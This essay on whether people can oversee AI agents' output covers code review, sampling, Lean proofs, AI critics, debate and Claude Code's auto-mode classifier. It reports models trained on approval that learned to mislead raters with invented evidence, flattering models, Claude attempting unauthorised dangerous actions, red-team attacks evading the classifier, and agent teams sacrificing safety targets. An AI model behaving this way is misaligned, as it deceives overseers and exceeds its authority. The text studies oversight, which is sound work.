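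The tests still missed 19 regressions, which are features that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team learned of them after the merge. In one case, a necessary step ran in test builds but disappeared from the version built for release. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number, which cut the limit on long filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. The team fixed all 19. It also set up a system that feeds Bun's parsers huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes, which led to about 15 more proposed fixes.

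Nineteen known regressions in a million lines is a good result, especially as the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The true number of regressions could be higher, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But the port shows that one person can responsibly accept far more work than he can read, if he has a good enough test of whether it is right.

A port is unusually easy to test because the old program defines the right answer, and for this one somebody had already spent years writing the tests. A new discovery response has no old version to match. One developer in the interview study thought people could stop reading agents' code altogether by taking full responsibility for the tests, but only if the specification fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted.

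### What happened to review in companies

Most companies don't have Bun's tests for everything they build, and their reviewers have had trouble keeping up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer merged. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.) By April 2026 the company had reached the goal, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

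The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number without one quadrupled. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment. Some of those approvals presumably followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if each person could carefully review only a fairly fixed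 amount and approved the rest without a careful reading.

The reduction in human review did the company no obvious harm. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. Human review may also never have caught many errors, in which case losing some of it would change little.

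Older data from more companies show the delay more clearly. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports figures that the analytics company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but the average pull request was 154% larger, review time rose by 91%, and bug counts rose by 9%. Whole organisations did not deliver software more often or more quickly.

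Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of those asked and easier for 22%. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before AI and 19% said less often. The response rate was only 9%, and people annoyed about reviewing may have been more likely to respond.

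Interviews by Newman and colleagues suggest that AI also makes a proper review take longer. Reviewers used to check trusted colleagues' work only lightly. Now they can't tell how much of a pull request the colleague has understood, or even read, so one engineer felt obliged to review everything as if an intern had written it. This means that drafts per day and hours per draft both rise in the earlier calculation.

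Unlike a company running its own agents, volunteers who maintain open-source software can't slow down the strangers who send them AI-generated work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-authored pull requests, most respondents reported a higher volume. Low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9% and a minor issue for another 34.8%. The problem is common, but these figures don't show that most reviewers are overwhelmed.

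Anthropic's employees probably use agents more than almost anyone. The company's own report, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week to check it if checking takes twice as long as reading.

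Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work easier to see. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the report. The agents also spend a good deal of time waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions occurred because an agent needed a person's input.

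### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in 2025 and found four ways they reviewed less. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Some took passing tests as proof the code was correct. Many skimmed the output, or the agent's own summary, for anything that looked odd. And when the work involved something they didn't know, such as a code library, they tended to trust the agent.

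Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that are too fast and complex to follow completely. The shortcuts save time, but each catches only certain kinds of error. A reviewer who checked a sound plan or skimmed the draft wouldn't notice the missing mailbox. Sumner's reliance on tests was a version of the second shortcut, but few projects have a test suite as good, and Sumner also used several other checks.

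The developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. This is a sensible way to divide attention as long as nobody later uses the prototype code in a real product.

### Checking a sample

Instead of skimming everything, a reviewer can check some outputs properly and leave the rest. This is sampling review. If a share *e* of outputs contain an error and she picks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are error-free is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, as in the rule of three. The chance that her sample contains at least one error is therefore

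1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With 100 checks and a 1% error rate, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance falls quickly as errors become rarer:

| Share of outputs with an error | Chance that 100 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The reviewer also has to recognise the error when she sees it. If she catches only 39% of errors, as the programmers in the earlier experiment did, *e* in the formula becomes 0.39*e*, and the 63% falls to 32%.

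Sampling is a very good way to measure an error rate. If a reviewer checks 400 randomly chosen contract summaries and finds 8 with serious mistakes, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%, provided that she recognises the mistakes. The estimate is almost as precise for 400,000 summaries as for 4,000, because its precision depends on how many she checks and hardly at all on how many there are. One person can therefore keep track of the quality of far more work than she could read.

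Reviewing a sample is not enough to correct the work, as the earlier example of rechecking 10% of an agent's documents showed. If just one output in a batch of 10,000 is a privileged letter that the agent should have held back, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it.

The rare error may also matter most. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs the firm $500 and affects 1% of outputs, while a disastrous one costs $5 million and affects one output in 10,000. Ordinary mistakes then cost an average of $5 per output, and disastrous ones cost $500. A sample of a few hundred outputs would give a fairly good estimate of the cost of ordinary mistakes, but it would almost certainly include no disastrous ones.

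Sampling gives more protection if the firm holds each batch until someone has checked the sample. If the agent has misunderstood privilege and made the same mistake in 5% of the documents, checking 100 of them will very probably reveal the mistake while the firm can still stop the whole batch. This works for common mistakes, but a single bad document in an otherwise good batch will usually get through.

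The reviewer can also weight the sample by risk. With 1,000 documents a day and time for 100, she might read all 60 that the agent would send outside the firm and 40 chosen at random from the rest. If the firm has correctly identified which documents could do the most damage, she will see all of them. If it hasn't, the random 40 give her some chance of finding out. She needs the random sample more on untested work, because nobody yet knows where the agent's worst mistakes will occur.

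### Is human review the scarce resource?

Some economists expect shortages of review to become widespread. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification depends on human time and experience. As work becomes cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it and take responsibility for it becomes the scarce resource. The paper warns that it then becomes rational for each company to deploy unverified systems, even as the risk to everyone grows. A firm saves the cost of review immediately, while its clients and others may bear much of the harm from an error.

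A simple cost model in *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover knowledge, has a similar implication. If producing a candidate result costs *g*, checking it costs *v*, and somebody checks every candidate, a budget *B* pays for

*B* / (*g* + *v*)

candidates. When *v* is much larger than *g*, making production cheaper achieves almost nothing. Suppose the agent's draft costs $5 and the associate's three hours cost $600. A free agent would reduce the cost per case by less than 1%, while halving the review time would nearly halve it. Bun's costs are less lopsided, but they point the same way. Sumner puts the price of the AI's work at about $165,000, and paying somebody $100 an hour to read the result at 400 lines an hour would have cost about $250,000.

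The best reply to the economists is that *v* isn't fixed. Once Bun's tests existed, running them again took very little effort, however much code the agents had written. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes detailed specifications that limit what the agent produces, so that there is less to review and it contains fewer errors. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues favoured something similar. They found organisational support for review, and having authors do more checking before they submit their work, among the most helpful changes.

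AI review tools don't necessarily solve the problem, though. In the same survey, 78% of respondents who were asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, possibly because those with the longest queues were the first to try it. Even so, the company still had a backlog when 82% of respondents had used AI for review.

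How much a tool can raise capacity depends on which part of the review it replaces. If the associate repeats the agent's search, each review takes nine hours, and she can check two drafts every three days. A program that checked the search log for missing mailboxes would bring the review back down to three hours, tripling her capacity to two drafts a day. It wouldn't shorten the rest of the review, so the firm would still need ten litigators to review all 20 of the agent's nightly drafts.

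## Can a person check work she could not have done herself?

Ten litigators could review the agent's 20 nightly drafts because any of them could have written one. Organisations also use agents for work that is too hard for the reviewer or outside her field. Whether she can still check it depends largely on how much easier it is to check than to do.

Computer scientists study this gap with a puzzle called 3-SAT, a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition is met. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and the obvious method is to try them all. But anyone can check a proposed combination by going down the list, without knowing how it was found.

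The opposite answer, that no combination works, is much harder to check, and nobody knows a quick general way to do it. The discovery agent's answers also differ in how hard they are to check. If it produces a document, the associate can open it and see whether it fits the request. If it writes that the client has no such documents, she has to review its search or repeat it.

A program is easy to check if somebody has written down exactly what it must do, in a form a computer can test. Bun's tests came close to this. But the specification has to be complete. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

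Legal strategy has no such test. To judge whether a client should settle, a lawyer has to estimate what a jury would do, which is most of the work of preparing the advice. A doctor checking a diagnosis needs to know which other diseases could explain the symptoms, and may have to examine the patient again. In a literature review, anyone can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the cited paper, but only someone who knows the field or repeats the search will notice that an important paper is missing. Most jobs need both kinds of checking, and a reviewer can easily spend all her time confirming details such as quotations without looking for omissions.

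### What a proof checker guarantees

The best evidence that people can check work far beyond their own ability comes from mathematics in 2026. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every definition and step has an exact meaning. A checking program then confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and a few standard axioms. If the proof passes with no steps left blank and no extra axioms, its final statement follows from those standard axioms, barring a bug in the checker. This holds however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

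In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. So people could understand the result, although nobody had found it in some 25 years. Knowing that the hypothesis was false probably helped, since researchers could look for a simpler argument without worrying that there was none.

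In 2016 Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem in quantum information theory, and the stronger form remained one of his favourite open problems. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that when he received OpenAI's proof of the stronger form, he presumed it was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version.

The Yang–Mills proof was harder for its reviewers to follow. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous mathematical questions, asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined and that it has a further property, the mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part in late October, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental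 physics is trustworthy*, the proof takes up about a million lines in Lean and 1,147 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The committee members wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" those pages, but they checked that the statement proved in Lean corresponded to the problem.

Five people therefore had good reason to accept a proof they couldn't have written and didn't fully understand. They still needed to understand the problem extremely well. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, wrote its official description with Edward Witten. Lean reduced how much they had to judge, but a reader who didn't know what a quantum field theory was couldn't have taken their place.

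### What people still have to judge

A proof checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the prize problems, contains some instructive mistakes. Reviewers found in September 2026 that its version of the Hodge conjecture, a claim about certain geometric objects, was true for a trivial reason. The definitions accidentally left no points in any of the objects, so there was nothing for the claim to be wrong about. (In the same sense, all the firm's summaries of German contracts are free of errors if it has never summarised one.)

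Another mistake affected P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The collection's definitions wrongly counted every problem as quick to check, which would have made the question easy to settle and the answer worthless, but the contributors have since fixed them. The Yang–Mills statement was so loose that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy its existence part, and the contributors have withdrawn it until somebody rewrites it. OpenAI's committee worked from a different formalisation, but these examples show why it focused on the statement.

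Experts can also disagree about what a statement should say. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak form of existence. Roughly, this means showing that a series of ever finer approximations has some limit, without establishing enough of the limit's properties. Woit points out that the official description of the problem excludes this form unless the proof also establishes those properties. The committee judged that the proof does solve the first half of the problem. Rerunning the Lean check can't settle this dispute, because it is about what "exists" should mean.

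Even when the formal statement is right, the explanation that comes with it may not be. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement and a false proof of it. The statement was that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1.

The false proof factorised the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that the Lean version had passed would have thought the original argument was sound.

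Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check its arguments themselves. A software team has a similar problem if it tests an agent's code but relies on the agent's untested description of how the code works.

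People also have to work out which results matter. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes how Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a major result in an intermediate step of a long OpenAI preprint about multiplying matrices. The result concerned the size of the circuit needed to tell whether a list contains duplicates, and researchers had been stuck on comparable problems since the early 1970s. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it. The Lean formalisation covered part of the matrix result but did not fully verify this step, so other researchers still have to check it.

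The practical value of the new 3-SAT algorithms needs a separate judgement too. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The refutation matters mainly because hundreds of other results assumed the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can use a weaker assumption from 1990 in much the same way.

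Finally, the Yang–Mills committee criticised the proof for not properly crediting the human work behind it. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Lean cannot detect a missing acknowledgement, just as a test suite cannot detect that an agent copied code without permission.

### When convincing the reviewer is enough

A model trained to write proofs that pass the proof checker Lean has to produce valid ones. Most reviewers have no such tool and accept work that convinces them, so a model trained to get their approval may succeed with convincing work even when it is wrong.

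Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that people would rate highly. This makes the model more accurate if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but if they can't, it can also score better by hiding its mistakes.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each output. After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

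The trained models had learned to defend false answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect ones still passed the evaluators' own tests. These were small models by current standards, and a reviewer with a whole afternoon might have caught more. But the researchers hadn't asked the models to deceive anyone, and rewarding them for approval was enough to produce this behavior.

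Later research has found the same gap between approval and quality in ordinary conversations. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which flattering models told people they were right more often than human judges did, and people preferred and trusted those models more. In another, users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs, values or actions had drifted away from reality. These studies weren't about professionals checking an agent's work, so they don't show how often a lawyer would approve a persuasive bad draft, but they give a vendor reason to doubt that a high approval rate means good drafts.

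Mitchell and colleagues warn of a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve fluent work too quickly, the developer treats their approvals as evidence of success, and training makes the next version's work even easier to approve without scrutiny. They don't report observing the complete loop in a deployed agent. As a precaution, the vendor could learn from errors the firm discovers later, not just from what the associate approved. Other AI systems might also help her by criticising or debating a draft, but she would then need some way to judge the critics.

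### Losing the skill that review needs

In an interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret*, Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, says he expects AI to take over much of the work of solving problems. People would still verify and explain the solutions, at least until next year. He notes that the same researchers have mostly done both. If they stop solving problems, they may lose some of the skill that lets them verify solutions.

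The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial control rooms and other automated systems. Designers automate a process because people are unreliable, but leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. She needs to be especially skilled then, because the situation is unusual, yet she has had little practice because the system normally does the work. Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it manually, which later operators would lack.

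A litigator who has handled discovery for ten years is like one of the first operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she will lose her ability to notice a strategic omission. A trainee who starts by reviewing such contracts may never acquire that ability. Both would probably catch fewer errors as a result, since the more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent errors.

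The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to point out possible growths during some examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

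Overseeing the AI requires this skill, because if the AI misses a growth, the patient depends on the doctor to see it. But the study was observational, and other things changed. The number of colonoscopies at the centres, including those done with the AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. A randomised trial could separate these explanations, for example by having some doctors keep working entirely without AI.

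Even if the whole drop was a loss of skill, three months is too short to show whether the loss would have grown, levelled off or disappeared with practice. The same may not happen to lawyers. Spotting a growth on a moving image takes quick visual attention, while deciding whether a letter is privileged takes knowledge of the law, which may fade more slowly. To measure skill loss in people who review agents, researchers would need to test the same reviewers' catch rates before and after months of reviewing, and compare the change with that of colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

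Some of the other evidence is even less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early research that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but connectivity doesn't measure whether they could find a mistake in somebody else's essay. The World Economic Forum article mentions flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors in about 55% of cases where the automation was wrong and the information they needed was available. These pilots were trained professionals, so automation bias explains their mistakes better than lost skill does. The distinction matters because a reviewer may recover her attention after a night's rest, but not a skill she hasn't used for two years.

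### Will reviewers adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". One objection they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This shows that adapting may be harder this time, but not that it is impossible. The programmers who reviewed an agent's code improved once they saw what they had missed, so whether office reviewers adapt may depend on whether their employers show them what they missed.

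Better tools might also solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that people seldom read explanations closely and that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. They add that no interface can make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise or the fatigue of approving prompts all day. Their argument is persuasive about tools that explain an agent's work, but less so about tools like Lean, which do part of the checking themselves and so reduce the skill the reviewer needs. No equivalent tool exists for settlement advice.

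Others expect alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on human preferences won't achieve this if the same tired reviewers supply the preferences. Even a perfectly aligned agent could make mistakes, such as overlooking a mailbox.

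They recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as pilots practise flying by hand. At the law firm, the associate could prepare one set of discovery responses a month without looking at the agent's draft. This would keep her in practice, and the firm could compare her answers with the agent's to see what each had missed.

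## Can another AI system do the reviewing?

The law firm could give the associate an AI system that reads each draft first and points out possible mistakes, leaving the decision to her. Or the firm could let the system approve most drafts and send her only those it marks as uncertain. That could get all 20 nightly drafts reviewed, but she would see few of them.

### AI critics

In an early test of the first arrangement, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). For much of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention.

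The critic found more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. The assisted reviews were no more complete than the critic's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The code samples were short, so the results may not apply to an agent's long jobs.

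A newer tool, described in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), also saved reviewers time. It checks a scientific paper's claims against other research and, where possible, runs the paper's code. Ten graduate students reviewed 36 papers. Unaided, they found 5.6 known issues per paper in 96 minutes. With the tool's report they found 9.4 in 25 minutes, and with a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they found 7.1 in 34 minutes.

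These figures may overstate the tool's performance, because annotators compiled the known issues from a list of claims the tool had extracted. They did correct the list and add to it. But the difference is large, and a similar speed-up in discovery would take the associate from two drafts a day to nearly eight.

How much an AI assistant helps depends on what it shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker was least confident, people working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and people who saw the search results and quotations the AI had found were right 73.3% of the time. Also showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict brought no clear gain overall, because they did better than unaided people when the verdict was right but worse when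 it was wrong. So the associate is probably better off seeing the list of mailboxes beside the search log than a message that the search looks complete.

Jain and colleagues also divided the work by confidence. Of 1,918 sentences, the AI decided those it was fairly sure about, and people who saw its evidence decided the other 280. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people didn't always struggle with the same sentences as the AI. A firm can't assume that either condition will hold for work on which the AI hasn't been tested.

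With practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate.

Critics also raise false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. OpenAI trained its own code reviewer to comment less often and be right more often. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making if

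*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F* > 0,

where *P* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it, and *F* is any further cost of a false alarm. Suppose the associate needs five minutes to check a comment, which costs the firm about $17, and an error costs $500. If a false alarm costs nothing beyond the checking, a comment is worth her time when it has at least a one in 30 chance of being right. The firm should therefore accept a noisier critic than most programmers would tolerate, unless the noise makes her stop reading the comments.

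### Debates between models

A reviewer who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a good criticism from a bad one. AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a solution. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a person decides which one is right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading an AI debate helps people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies. Non-experts chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

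Guessing would give 50%, so debate took people from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better. They started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. Groups that voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to confident members, reached 65.3%, but group discussion added no improvement.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. A single adviser is fairly easy to outperform, at least in the newer experiment, where the adviser argued for each statement in turn and was therefore wrong half the time by design. When Jain and colleagues gave their fact-checkers two opposing AI arguments, the fact-checkers did no better than unaided people and worse than those who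 saw only the evidence.

At the law firm, debate would suit a question such as whether a letter is privileged, because both sides can point to the letter. Debate wouldn't reveal the missing mailbox unless one of the debaters had looked for it.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

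### Auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, in which an AI classifier replaces most approval prompts, is an example of the second arrangement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that routine steps, such as reading files or editing those in the current project, skip the classifier. The classifier judges riskier actions, including running commands and sending data elsewhere. It considers what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

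When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

In March 2026 Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. It missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In each case an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

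Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes this as a pilot for developing Apollo's testing methods. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But an update that improves a reviewer overall can still introduce new misses. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

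Anthropic wrote that 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Anthropic looked for evidence from ordinary use in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious if it rated at least 7 on a ten-point scale.

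This comparison is weaker than it looks. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. An AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower in that mode even if it prevents no harm.

The classifier also did far better than the paid testers in the experiment described earlier, but a careful engineer might do better than either. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

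None of this helps the firm judge whether a discovery response is any good. The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether it is authorised. If an agent fails to search a mailbox, there is no action for the classifier to block.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

As with people, a second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 60% of errors together miss 36% if their misses are independent, but still 60% if they have exactly the same blind spot. For cases in between, let *m* be the share that each misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Both then miss

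*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.60 and *ρ* = 0.56, this is about 49%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured that correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking AI judges to choose the better of two answers. Three leading models, a GPT, a Claude and a Grok, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

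Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The three leading models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges based on smaller models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than their average individual accuracy of 92%.

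Using a reviewer from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's models were with one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that the two types erred in many of the same places.

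The reviewer can also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. OpenAI's code reviewer and its coding agent use the same underlying model for different tasks. To watch for shared blind spots, Trębacz and colleagues compare the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written code. Code changes followed 46% of its comments on code written entirely by the agent and 53% of its comments on human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that no clean measurement exists.

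Giving the reviewer different evidence may catch more errors than choosing a different model. If the agent overlooked a mailbox because it wasn't in the case file, any model that reads only that file may overlook it too, but a reviewer with the client's staff list might notice the omission.

### When agents review one another

Companies also use teams of agents, in which some plan, some do the work and some review it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose what to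 sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, a team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

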